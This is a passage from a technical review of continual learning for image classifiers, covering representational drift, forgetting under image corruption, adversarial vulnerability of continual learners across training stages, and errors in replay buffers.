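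Deng and colleagues tested whether the directions of drift depend on what a network has learned or only on which directions are easy to change in that network. They took networks in the same state, gave them different second tasks, and then trained them on identical data. Each network's later drift favoured the directions from its own second task over those from its counterpart's, so experience matters as well as architecture. But the two sets of directions overlapped considerably, by 44% to 59% on CIFAR-10, and all the networks started from pretrained weights. Early drift indicates which subspace later drift will tend to use, but not where in that subspace a stored image will end up or whether the image will cross a boundary.

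Blocking movement in these directions slowed the learning of new tasks more than blocking random directions did, although both removed a similar amount of drift. The effect on old tasks was less consistent. If all drift were harmful, we would expect blocking it to clearly help the old tasks.

### Drift without forgetting

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) reports the clearest case of large drift with little forgetting. Si and Qin used replay to train a recurrent network, which processes its input over time, on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. At every checkpoint they tested the network on all the tasks learned so far, and nearly all the accuracies were 0.95 or higher. The few exceptions were mostly tasks of one family tested just after the network had started on an opposing family.

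Over the same period, the network's internal activity for fixed trials of an early task changed a great deal. The correlation between activity at two checkpoints, computed over all units and all moments of a trial, fell with each task learned between them and reached 0.59 across the full sequence. The correlation ended at about 0.63 for each unit's average activity and about 0.43 for each unit's time course.

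Drift and forgetting are therefore different quantities. Neuroscientists build this distinction into their definition of representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance. Feature drift in the broader sense includes both harmless and harmful changes, so an experiment has to measure accuracy separately.

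Si and Qin also penalised movement of the first task's features during replay, in an image classifier. Accuracy on the first task stayed the same, but the network learned new tasks less well as the penalty increased. Caccia and colleagues, by contrast, gained accuracy by reducing drift, but their method, ER-ACE, does not penalise movement. It removes one cause of abrupt and useless movement at the task boundary and lets the features change afterwards. *Layerwise Proximal Replay* does restrict movement, but allows gradual change. The three results are compatible if slow drift is part of learning and sudden drift causes most of the harm.

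The results from the recurrent network may not generalize to other settings. Si and Qin tested it in the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, old features that drift towards a new class can cause errors that knowledge of the task would prevent. The 18 tasks are also very different from image classification, where the same amount of drift could be more harmful.

### What the measures of drift can miss

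The most direct measure is the distance between an image's saved features and its current ones. It is easy to compute and shows when features move, but it ignores direction. In the airplane example, B and F both moved by 1.5, but only F crossed the boundary. Distance also depends on scale. If all features double in length, every image has moved, although the head's ranking of the classes may not have changed. Caccia and colleagues normalise the features before computing their drift curves, which avoids this problem but hides any real change in length. Even then, distance can be a weak guide to accuracy. In one of their comparisons, the average drift of stored features during the second task was $0.025 \pm 0.006$ with a protective loss and about 0.03 for the two alternatives. That difference is within the error, yet final accuracies differed by more than ten points.

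Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangement of a whole set of images. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the features of the same images before and after training, with the mean subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the arrangement of the images' features is the same up to rotation, shift and overall scale, and lower if the images have moved relative to one another. It is therefore useful for finding structure that persists as features drift. In the image classifiers of Si and Qin, CKA was much more stable than the features of individual images. But a rotation or shift that CKA ignores can make every prediction wrong if the head is not adjusted to match.

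A linear probe measures whether the features still separate the classes. It can miss errors in the network's own head, which is why it is used to isolate deep forgetting, but it can also miss information that only a nonlinear classifier could use. Its accuracy does not measure the margin between classes, so accuracy on clean images may stay the same even if the features have become easier to disturb.

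The three cases below illustrate the differences using the six airplanes and two deer. In two of them, all features rotate by 180 degrees around the origin; the head rotates with them in one case and stays unchanged in the other. The third case is the drift from the earlier table. Distance and CKA are calculated for the six airplanes, and the probe separates airplanes from deer.

| Case | Mean distance | CKA | Linear probe | Errors on unstored airplanes |
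|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and head both turn | 4.9 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Features turn, head stays | 4.9 | 1.00 | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Drift towards fitting the deer | 1.25 | 0.87 | 100% | 2 of 4 |

The first two cases have the same values on all three measures, yet the network forgets nothing in one and everything in the other, because none of the measures takes the actual head into account. They need to be considered alongside the network's accuracy on old images from outside the buffer. If that accuracy drops but the probe's accuracy doesn't, the problem is in the head. If both drop, the features have lost information.

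t-SNE is a way of drawing high-dimensional features in two dimensions. It tries to keep close neighbours close, and sacrifices larger distances to do so. A plot may therefore show whether the images of a class still cluster together, but the gap between two clusters on the page says little about the gap in the network. The result also depends on settings and on a random start. Two plots made separately for two checkpoints can look different even if the features have not moved, and for any comparison over time the features of all checkpoints have to go into one joint plot. Si and Qin did this with UMAP, a related technique, and treat the picture as qualitative only. The same caution applies to the drift plots for ADRM, a replay method that perturbs its stored samples: without distances and held-out accuracy beside them, they cannot show how much drift the method prevents or whether that drift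 would have caused forgetting.

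## How much retained knowledge survives natural image corruption?

Suppose a continual learner has finished its last task and classifies 75% of clean airplane images correctly, but only 40% of foggy ones. Forgetting during later training may have caused the lower accuracy, or the network may have handled fog just as badly when it first learned airplanes. The only way to tell is to compare the 40% with its accuracy on the same foggy images at that earlier point.

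### Initial fragility and later loss

Let $a^c_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$'s test images with corruption $c$, after the network has trained on task $i$. Forgetting under corruption is calculated from these accuracies in the same way as ordinary forgetting. It is the drop in each earlier task's accuracy from its best value, averaged over those tasks.

Initial fragility is the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy right after the network has learned the task. If corrupted accuracy was at its best at that moment, the whole distance from clean accuracy at the start to corrupted accuracy at the end splits into fragility and forgetting:

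$$a_{j,j} - a^c_{T,j} = \big[a_{j,j} - a^c_{j,j}\big] + \big[a^c_{j,j} - a^c_{T,j}\big].$$

Here are two invented networks with the same final accuracies on task 1.

| Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Clean, after task 1 | Fog, after task 1 | Clean, at the end | Fog, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 95 | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| Network B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 40 |

Both networks' accuracy on foggy images ends 55 points below their original accuracy on clean images. For network A, 45 of those points come from initial fragility and 10 from forgetting. For network B, 10 come from initial fragility and 45 from forgetting. Network A needed better training for fog on task 1, while network B was initially robust to fog but lost that robustness. Testing only at the end of training can't distinguish these two cases, even if the test includes clean images.

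A network that starts at 15% accuracy in fog can lose at most 15 points, so we should also compare the share of accuracy each network retains. Network A retained about the same share on foggy images (80%) as on clean ones (79%), while Network B retained only 47% on foggy images.

In the class-incremental setting, some of the loss again comes from the growing number of classes, and fog may make the new classes especially easy to confuse with the old ones. A network trained on all the classes at once would be a useful control.

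The extra measurements take a manageable amount of compute. Suppose CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, is split into ten tasks. Testing every task learned so far after each new one, on all 95 corrupted versions, means classifying about 5.2 million images. That is about as many images as in 100 passes over the training set, but without the weight updates.

### Three tests on CIFAR-100-C

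CIFAR-100-C applies the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C to the test images of CIFAR-100. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it to compare their method, also called PASS++, with two replay methods, UCIR and DER, which each stored 15 images per class. PASS++ stores no images. It keeps the mean feature vector of each old class and adds random noise to it to make artificial samples for later training. DER (Dynamically Expandable Representation, not Dark Experience Replay) adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones.

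Each network learned 50 classes first and then 5 more in each of ten phases. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 corruption types, all at the mildest of five severities. Every type lowered accuracy, but brightness, snow and fog lowered it less than Gaussian noise did. DER's accuracy fell from 66.73% on clean images to 47.79% under Gaussian noise.

These figures are averages over all stages of training, including the first, when the network had no earlier task to forget. Accuracy at each stage covers every class seen so far. DER's clean accuracy falls from 80.86% with the first 50 classes to 57.38% at the end. The averages don't show whether a network was fragile from the start or became fragile later, because a constant gap of 19 points between clean and noisy accuracy would give the same average as a gap that grew evenly from 0 to 38 points. Zhu and colleagues calculate forgetting task by task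 on clean images (23 points for PASS++ in this setting), but report no such figure for corrupted ones.

Another experiment in *PASS++* allows a comparison between stages, although it uses rotation instead of natural corruption. Zhu and colleagues averaged each network's outputs over an image and three copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The replay methods DER and PODNet had not learned to classify rotated images, so the copies disrupted their predictions.

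| Accuracy over all classes seen (%) | 50 classes, upright only | 50 classes, with rotated copies | 100 classes, upright only | 100 classes, with rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 80.86 | 75.02 | 57.38 | 37.86 |
| PODNet | 82.14 | 80.82 | 49.45 | 37.09 |

The performance drop caused by the disturbance grew from 6 to 20 points for DER and from 1 to 12 for PODNet. For DER it had already reached 16.5 points after the first phase, when the number of classes had only grown from 50 to 55. Five extra classes can hardly explain that increase, so the retraining itself probably made the network less tolerant. We don't know whether the same happens with fog or sensor noise, but the result is a good reason not to assume that fragility stays constant.

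Tran, Vargas and Than (2026), in *LCA*, tested a learner with a pretrained backbone and no stored images. The backbone is a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each task, the method trains a small set of additional weights and merges them with those of earlier tasks. The merged backbone no longer quite fits the old classification heads, and Local Classifier Alignment (LCA) retrains the heads to repair this. It describes each class by a Gaussian distribution over features, draws artificial samples $z$ and $z'$ from it, and minimises

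$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(h,z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z,z'}\big[\,|\ell(h,z)-\ell(h,z')|\,\big],$$

averaged over the classes, where $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. The second term penalises uneven losses within a class. If half the samples have a loss of 0.1 and half a loss of 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the expected difference is 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 0.54, compared with 0.50 if every sample had a loss of 0.5.

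This may help with corruption, because a damaged image's features are often some distance from its class mean. However, the Gaussians come from clean images, so they may not extend in the direction that fog or noise moves the features. Tran and colleagues prove an error bound with terms for uneven losses and drift in the class features, but none for corruption at test time.

In one experiment, LCA raised mean accuracy by more than 2 points on CIFAR-100-C, across all 19 corruption types and five severities, and by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-P, which contains slightly shifted, rotated or noisy versions of each image. Both results are overall means, not accuracies for each task. LCA also raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 92.8% to 94.8%. Because the gains on clean and corrupted images are similar, LCA looks more like a generally better classifier than one with a special tolerance for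 corruption. The comparison is rough, since the clean figures are averages over the stages of training.

The third test comes closest to ordinary replay. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) introduces SACK and adds it to iCaRL, a replay method, with a buffer of 2,000 images. SACK changes the order in which the network trains on new data. A language model lists visual attributes of each new class, such as round ears for a bear, and SACK compares them with the attributes the network's last layer already responds to. Early in a task, SACK samples the more familiar classes more often, and by the end it samples all of them equally.

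Kundargi and colleagues trained both versions on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and tested them with reduced contrast, frost and JPEG compression at severities 1, 3 and 5. At low and moderate severity, SACK often led by 3 to 5 points after most tasks. At the highest severity the two versions differed little, perhaps because the images no longer contained enough usable information. The test didn't include noise or blur, although Gaussian noise was among the most damaging corruptions for the learners in *PASS++*.

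Kundargi and colleagues also report overall accuracy after each task, but not forgetting under corruption. On clean images, SACK raised iCaRL's final accuracy from 49.35% to 50.50%, but the average change in a task's accuracy between learning it and the end of training went from −17.92 to −19.57 points. iCaRL with SACK forgot slightly more but still finished ahead because it had learned the tasks better initially. Its lead on corrupted images could also come from better initial learning.

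### A pretrained model before and after continual learning

*Mind the Gap* (2025) provides the before-and-after measurement missing from the CIFAR-100-C tests, but for pretrained knowledge rather than an earlier task. It uses CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. The experiment trained CLIP on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting with three methods, then tested it on ImageNet photographs corrupted at severity 3.

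| Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet (%) | Defocus blur | Contrast | Frost | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before training | 41.95 | 55.07 | 38.23 | 43.20 |
| After MagMax | 43.51 | 52.10 | 36.75 | 41.43 |
| After MOE4CL | 44.24 | 54.82 | 34.75 | 36.09 |
| After the method of *Mind the Gap* | 44.65 | 56.02 | 37.71 | 42.47 |

CLIP already misclassified more than half of the noisy photographs before it saw CIFAR-100. Continual training then lowered accuracy on them by 0.7 to 7.1 points, leaving 84% to 98% of the original accuracy. With every method, most of the errors on noisy images therefore predated continual training. On defocused images, all three methods improved on the original model. *Mind the Gap* attributes this to the low resolution of CIFAR-100, whose images already look slightly blurred.

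The definition of forgetting uses the best earlier accuracy, not the first, because later tasks can teach a network to cope with a corruption, as that improvement shows. Determining how much of the losses is specific to corruption would require clean ImageNet accuracy before and after, because a model that forgot some ImageNet classes would also do worse on noisy pictures of them.

### Learning from corrupted streams

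So far the training images were clean. If the training stream contains corrupted images, the network might learn to cope with the corruption or learn features of the corruption instead of the objects.

Research on test-time adaptation, in which a trained network keeps updating itself on the unlabelled images it has to classify, gives some reason for optimism. In the usual experiment, which *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) follows, the network goes through 15 corruption types in turn at the highest severity, without being told when the type changes. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports an average error on corrupted ImageNet of 82.0% for a network that does not adapt and 54.8% for the best method. Since this improvement requires no new labels, the network must have retained much of the knowledge it seemed to lack, but could not apply it until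 it adjusted to the corrupted images. However, the classes stay the same throughout, so this setting avoids the competition between old and new classes that causes much of the forgetting in replay.

There is less evidence on corrupted training data with new tasks. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) corrupted part of the sensor data from machines that ran under changing conditions. Average accuracy was 87.67% with 20% of the samples affected at a noise rate of 5%, and 86.35% with 40% affected at a rate of 30%. The paper calls the second result a significant reduction, but it is only 1.3 points lower despite much more noise. The model also used data augmentation, which may have protected it, and average accuracy again does not separate poor learning from forgetting.

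It also matters whether the damage is spread over the stream or tied to one task. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) uses the second design to make tasks less similar to each other. For example, it distorts all the training images of the first CIFAR-10 task as if through frosted glass and leaves the others clean. Every image that a replay method then stores from that task is damaged, and the network never sees a sharp one again. If damage is spread evenly, the buffer still holds some clean images of each class. (Damage to the stored labels alone can increase forgetting too, as *BBR-Net* (2026) found for outlines of the heart in medical scans.)

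The theory of Ding and colleagues suggests that noise throughout the stream should make forgetting worse, because the ratio that determines retention has the cube of the noise level in its denominator. Adding independent noise as strong as the existing noise to every image would raise the noise level by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, dividing the ratio by about 2.8. A task that was safely above the retention threshold could then fall below it. The machinery result does not show such a drop, but its noise affected only part of the data, and the theory describes a much simpler network.

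Any gain from training on corrupted data also needs to be tested on other types of corruption. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on 15 corruption types and tests the second on the remaining four.

A larger buffer improves accuracy on clean images. In *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026), the average accuracy of ER-ACE on split CIFAR-100 rose from 41.79% with 100 randomly chosen stored images to 72.95% with 5,000. Some of this benefit probably carries over to corrupted images, because a network that retains a class better can tolerate more corruption before it makes an error. But storing more clean images does not expose the network to corruptions such as fog. A larger buffer should therefore reduce forgetting under corruption more than it reduces initial fragility.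 Testing this prediction requires measuring the two separately.

### Does clean accuracy predict corrupted accuracy?

Accuracy on clean images predicts accuracy on corrupted ones when learners differ widely in clean accuracy. A network that recognises only 30% of clean images is unlikely to do better when they are foggy, so it will almost always be less accurate in fog than one that recognises 90% of clean images and tolerates fog moderately well. The prediction is much less reliable among learners with similar clean accuracy.

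In *Mind the Gap*, MagMax and MOE4CL reach nearly the same clean accuracy after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, 76.84% and 76.20%. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, MagMax is 5.3 points better under Gaussian noise and MOE4CL is 2.7 points better with reduced contrast. The clean and corrupted images come from different datasets, so the comparison is imperfect, but no single clean score could predict a ranking that changes with the type of corruption. A method can also do well on clean images and badly on corrupted ones overall, as MEMO did in ADRM's comparison on 19 corruption types.

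## Do continual learners become easier to attack as they learn more tasks?

A network trained with replay but without adversarial training has robust accuracy close to zero on CIFAR-10, so later tasks can't lower it much further. They can still make the network easier to attack if a smaller perturbation becomes enough to fool it, or if an attacker can succeed without access to the current weights.

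### Early evidence on handwritten digits

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight continual learning methods on MNIST. Most of these methods store no images. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to produce images of old tasks. The researchers used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. They ran each attack in an untargeted version, where any wrong answer counts as a success, and a targeted version, where the network has to give a particular wrong answer.

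In the class-incremental setting, the only method tested was iCaRL, which started with two digits and learned one more at a time. Its accuracy was 90.4% on clean images, but 0.5% under untargeted FGSM, 3.7% under PGD and 0.1% under Carlini-Wagner. In the task-incremental setting, EWC fell from 98.5% to 23.6% under FGSM and to 63.1% under PGD. DGR fell from 99.5% to 53.3% and 81.1%. (The table captions call these figures reductions in accuracy, but then one method would have lost 98.6 points from a clean accuracy of 98.2%.)

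Some of these numbers are strange. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM within the same size limit, yet here it did much less. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack almost wiped out iCaRL's accuracy but left DGR's at exactly 99.5%. It seems more likely that the attacks were poorly configured in these cases than that the networks withstood them.

Khan and colleagues also report that older tasks were more vulnerable than recent ones. But they compared different tasks after training, and some digits may be easier to attack than others. As with fog, they would need to test the same digits right after the network learned them and again at the end to show that vulnerability grew. To keep ordinary forgetting out of the result, the tests should count only images that the network classifies correctly without the attack.

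### Attacks computed on an earlier stage

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, do count only such images. They tested whether someone with an old copy of a continual learner could use it to attack the final version. Let $x'_a$ be an image perturbed with the network $f_a$ from stage $a$, let $f_T$ be the final network, and let $\mathcal{D}_{1:a}$ be the test images of all classes learned up to stage $a$. The attack success rate is

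$$\text{ASR}_{a\to T} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{1:a} : f_T(x)=y \text{ and } f_T(x'_a)\neq y\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{1:a} : f_T(x)=y\}}.$$

If the final network classifies 600 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the perturbation makes it misclassify 420 of those, the rate is 0.70. The other 400 images don't count, so forgetting them does not raise the rate.

Kim and Lee used Split-MNIST with five stages of two digits and Split-CIFAR100 with ten stages of ten classes. They tested four methods that store images: iCaRL, ER-ACE, its relative ER-AML, which trains on distances between features, and GDumb, which trains only on its buffer. None of them included adversarial training. These are some of the results on Split-CIFAR100, with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255:

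| Attack success rate on the final network | PGD from stage 1 | PGD from stage 9 | PGD, direct | AutoAttack from stage 1 | AutoAttack from stage 9 | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.702 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| GDumb | 0.706 | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.110 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
| ER-ACE | 0.840 | 0.796 | 0.821 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
| ER-AML | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

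With PGD, a network that knew only the first ten classes was enough to cause errors on at least 70% of the images that the final network would have classified correctly. FGSM transferred about as well. For iCaRL its success rate was 0.697 from stage 1 and 0.836 in a direct attack. (The paper's text attributes these two figures to GDumb, but its table lists them under iCaRL.)

AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack for all four methods, but it transferred much less, probably because it stops at the first change that fools the network under attack, while FGSM always uses the full size limit. A change that barely fools the stage-1 network may not be enough to fool the final one.

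On Split-MNIST, perturbations from iCaRL's first stage had a success rate of 0.774 with all three attacks, compared with 0.953 for direct attacks. For the other three methods, the success rate of even direct attacks never exceeded 0.19. That is surprisingly low for networks without adversarial training, especially as the limit on perturbation size was 0.3, almost ten times the limit on CIFAR-100. The low rates may reflect a problem with the attacks, as in the earlier MNIST study.

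Kim and Lee conclude that perturbations transfer better from later stages. This holds for iCaRL under FGSM and PGD, and mostly on Split-MNIST, but not for ER-ACE on Split-CIFAR100, where perturbations from stage 1 succeeded more often than those from stage 9 and even more often than the direct attack. This could be due to how the success rate is defined. Perturbations from stage 1 are tested on the ten oldest classes and those from stage 9 on 90 classes, so both the attacking network and the test images change. If the oldest classes are the easiest to attack, stage 1 has an advantage. Testing every stage on the same ten classes would separate the two effects.

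### Does similarity between stages explain the transfer?

Perturbations generally transfer better between similar networks, and a continual learner usually starts each stage with the weights from the previous one. Kim and Lee therefore compared each earlier stage with the final network on Split-MNIST, using the cosine similarity of the weights and the CKA of the features. Both measures were higher for later stages, and so was the success of transferred attacks relative to direct ones. However, each method has only four earlier stages, and anything else that changes steadily during training would show a similar correlation with transfer success.

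GDumb allows a better test because it trains a new network on its buffer at each stage, so its final network does not inherit the first stage's weights. If inherited weights were the main cause of transfer, perturbations from GDumb's first stage should transfer much worse than those from iCaRL's. With PGD they transferred about equally well (0.706 and 0.702), so transfer does not always require inherited weights.

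The results differ with AutoAttack. From stage 1, its success rate was 0.110 for GDumb and between 0.273 and 0.648 for the three methods that keep their weights. Keeping weights may therefore matter for perturbations that fit the attacked network more closely. But from stage 5, the rate for GDumb was 0.533, higher than for ER-ACE (0.363) and ER-AML (0.327).

GDumb's networks share an architecture and some of their training images, and they may also start from the same random weights, so similarity in a broad sense could still explain the transfer. But the GDumb results count against the narrower argument that continual learners are especially exposed because each stage continues from the previous one.

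### Is the loss getting steeper?

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because stage 4 is exactly as similar to stage 5 as stage 5 is to stage 4. Kim and Lee ran PGD in both directions on Split-MNIST and found that attacks on the later network succeeded more often:

| Attack success rate | From stage 4 to stage 5 | From stage 5 to stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.941 | 0.843 |
| GDumb | 0.109 | 0.047 |
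| ER-ACE | 0.118 | 0.108 |
| ER-AML | 0.127 | 0.094 |

They attribute the difference to a loss that becomes steeper with each stage. Their measure is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the image,

$$L_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla_x J(\theta_t, x_i, y_i)\rVert_2,$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\theta_t$ the weights after stage $t$. When this gradient is longer, a perturbation of the same size can raise the loss more. On Split-MNIST it grew over the stages, as did the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights.

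The asymmetry has another possible explanation, though. Suppose stage 5 adds the digits 8 and 9. A perturbation computed on the stage-5 network may push a 3 towards the 8s, but the stage-4 network has not been trained on 8s, so its prediction may not change. A perturbation computed on the stage-4 network can only push the 3 towards digits that the stage-5 network has also been trained on. The later network would then be easier to attack even if its loss were no steeper.

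A longer loss gradient also doesn't always mean that the network reacts more strongly to changes in the image. For the logistic loss of a linear classifier, the gradient's length is the length of the weight vector times the probability given to the wrong class. If an image has a score of 3, that probability is 0.05. If later training changes only the classifier's bias and the score falls to 0.3, the probability becomes 0.43. The loss gradient is now nine times as long, but a given perturbation still shifts the score by the same amount because the weights haven't changed. The image is easier to attack because it is closer to the decision boundary. A growing loss gradient can therefore be a sign of partial forgetting.

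Adding classes may also make the loss steeper under any kind of training, so this experiment, too, needs jointly trained networks as a control.

### How robustness can disappear without forgetting

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* provides more direct evidence about gradients. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) started with networks that already had some robustness, then tried to preserve their gradients.

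A classifier can keep the same outputs on old images and still become easier to attack. For example, a linear classifier computes the score $s = 3x_1 + 0x_2$, and the second pixel is zero in every image of the old task. Training on a new task changes the score to $3x_1 + 4x_2$. All old images keep the same scores, so the classifier has forgotten nothing, but an attacker can now also lower the score by changing the second pixel. The image $(0.5, 0)$ has a score of 1.5. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, the worst perturbation before the new task lowered the score by $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, to 0.6. After the new task, it lowers the score by $0.3 \times (3 + 4) = 2.1$, to −0.6, and the classifier makes an error.

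Replaying unperturbed old images can't prevent this, because their loss has not changed. The same weakness lets a head go wrong in directions where the stored features don't vary, but under adversarial noise the attacker chooses the direction.

An earlier method, gradient projection memory (GPM), restricts weight updates so that the outputs for old images stay roughly the same. Let $X^l_p$ be the inputs to layer $l$ for images $X_p$ of an old task, and $\Delta W^l$ the change in that layer's weights. GPM approximately enforces the first of these conditions, and the method of Ru and colleagues, double gradient projection (DGP), enforces both:

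$$X^l_p\,\Delta W^l = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial X^l_p}{\partial X_p}\,\Delta W^l = 0.$$

The second condition preserves the network's response to small changes in an image. In the example, the update $(0, 4)$ satisfies the first condition but violates the second. The second condition would forbid any update to the first layer, so Ru and colleagues gave each task its own first layer, both in their own method and in the methods they compared it with.

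In one experiment, networks learned ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels. Every task used adversarial training combined with GPM, DGP or GEM, which uses stored samples to keep updates from raising the loss on old tasks. As the networks learned more tasks, their accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack fell with GPM and GEM, but fell much less with DGP. Since GPM already protects the outputs, DGP's advantage is fairly good evidence that changes in the gradients contribute to the loss of robustness.

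When Ru and colleagues combined GEM with a penalty on large input gradients instead of adversarial training, it did well on the MNIST tasks under FGSM and PGD but much worse under AutoAttack. Researchers who used only the two simpler attacks could have concluded that stored samples were enough to preserve robustness.

DGP also leaves fewer directions for learning new tasks, and on Split-CIFAR100 its clean accuracy was slightly below that of GPM. Ru and colleagues used somewhat smaller perturbations than is usual. On CIFAR-100 each task had its own output layer, so the results don't cover competition between old and new classes.

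*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) measured how far the input gradients for each task's test images moved between learning that task and the end of training, in the class-incremental setting. On split CIFAR-10, the average distance was 1.641 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.582 with FLAIR, the paper's method for preserving the network's response to perturbations. The distance also includes changes in the gradient's direction, so a large value does not necessarily mean that the loss became steeper.

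### Transferred attacks on adversarially trained learners

Kim and Lee also tested attacks from earlier stages against FLAIR, FLAIR+ (FLAIR with stronger data augmentation), and TABA, which mixes training images near the decision boundary. All three methods lowered the attack success rate on Split-CIFAR100, but FGSM perturbations from stage 9 still succeeded almost half the time.

For comparison, Cho and colleagues attack FLAIR directly. With a buffer of 2,000 images, they report that its accuracy falls from 38.66% on clean images to 17.04% under PGD-20 with the same size limit of 8/255. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without it, the attack succeeded on 56% of the images that FLAIR had classified correctly. The same calculation gives 53% for FLAIR+ and 72% for TABA. The old network is thus a fairly good substitute for the current one, although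 the two papers' training runs may differ.

Kim and Lee take their result as a reason to develop defences specifically against attacks from earlier stages. But a transferred perturbation obeys the same size limit as a direct one, so a network that correctly classified every allowed perturbation of an image would also withstand those computed on its earlier versions. The transfer results therefore don't reveal a weakness that a sufficiently strong direct attack would miss. They matter in practice because keeping the current weights secret offers little protection if an attacker has an old version.

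### Why some perturbations stop working

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*. They found that ordinary perturbations computed on the first stage often fail after a network has learned more classes. MIFGSM, a standard attack that repeats FGSM in small steps with momentum, had an average success rate of only 17.94% against iCaRL on CIFAR-100. Kim and Lee measured about 70% for the same method and dataset with perturbations from stage 1.

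The number of added classes doesn't explain the gap, because both experiments began with ten classes and added ten at a time up to 100. The limit on the size of the attacker's changes doesn't explain it either, because Liu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the limit in the other experiment, which should have made their attacks more successful.

The metrics differ because Liu and colleagues count all test images, not just those the network classifies correctly, and average over all ten stages instead of using only the last. The average includes the first stage, where the attacked network is the one used to compute the perturbation. If success declines over time, as they report, the average is higher than the success rate at the final stage, so averaging can't explain their low figure.

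The results most likely differ because the attacks have different goals. Kim and Lee count any wrong answer as a success, while Liu and colleagues count only a particular wrong class chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they set untargeted attacks aside because a large enough perturbation will mislead these networks anyway, so the two papers largely agree. For example, a perturbation meant to make the network classify a bus as a road may, after several updates, make it answer "tank" instead. Kim and Lee would count that as a success, but Liu and colleagues would not.

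Adding classes widens the gap between the success rates of untargeted and targeted attacks. Suppose a perturbation makes the network guess at random. With ten classes, an untargeted attack succeeds 90% of the time and a targeted one 10%. With 100 classes, the rates are 99% and 1%.

The goal may not explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues look for one perturbation that works on every image, which is harder than computing a separate one for each image, as Kim and Lee do. The networks also differ. Measuring how often the same perturbations cause any error, and how often they cause the intended one, would show how much of the gap is due to the goal.

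Even targeted perturbations can last longer if the attacker designs them to. SAE, an attack by Liu and colleagues, had an average success rate of 50.07% on CIFAR-100 across nine continual learning methods, compared with 21.64% for MIFGSM. Across five of those methods, average success ranged from 18% when the target class was "cloud" to 87% when it was "bicycle".

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary perturbations to drift in the old classes, so that a change that once led to the target class no longer does. The differences between continual learning methods fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, MIFGSM succeeded 13.41% of the time against plain replay, 36.85% against DER, which freezes its old feature extractors, and 44.17% against PODNet, which penalises changes in intermediate features. The order was the same on ImageNet-100, with rates of 9.36%, 26.23% and 68.02%. Limiting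 feature drift may therefore preserve old weaknesses as well as old knowledge. Simple fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, had a rate of only 7.29% on CIFAR-100, but a network that has forgotten the target class will hardly ever predict it, even under attack.

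## What happens when the stored samples are mislabelled, outdated or tampered with?

The attacks described so far changed only the images that a trained network had to classify. A faulty sample in the memory buffer changes what the network learns, and replay repeats the fault for as long as the sample stays in the buffer.

### How often does the network see a stored error?

Suppose a task has $N$ new images, training makes $E$ passes over them, and each batch combines $b$ new images with $r$ images from a buffer of size $m$. During the task, the network sees each new image $E$ times and each stored image, on average,

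$$\frac{E\,N\,r}{b\,m}$$

times. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, in *EARL* (2026), train on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of 5,000 images, with 50 passes per task and a batch size of 32. If ordinary replay adds 32 stored images to each batch, a buffer of 500 shows each of them 500 times per task, ten times as often as a new image. An image from the first task that stays in the buffer to the end returns about 4,500 times. With 2,000 slots, the count falls to 125 per task. The batch size makes no difference as long as $r$ and $b$ are equal.

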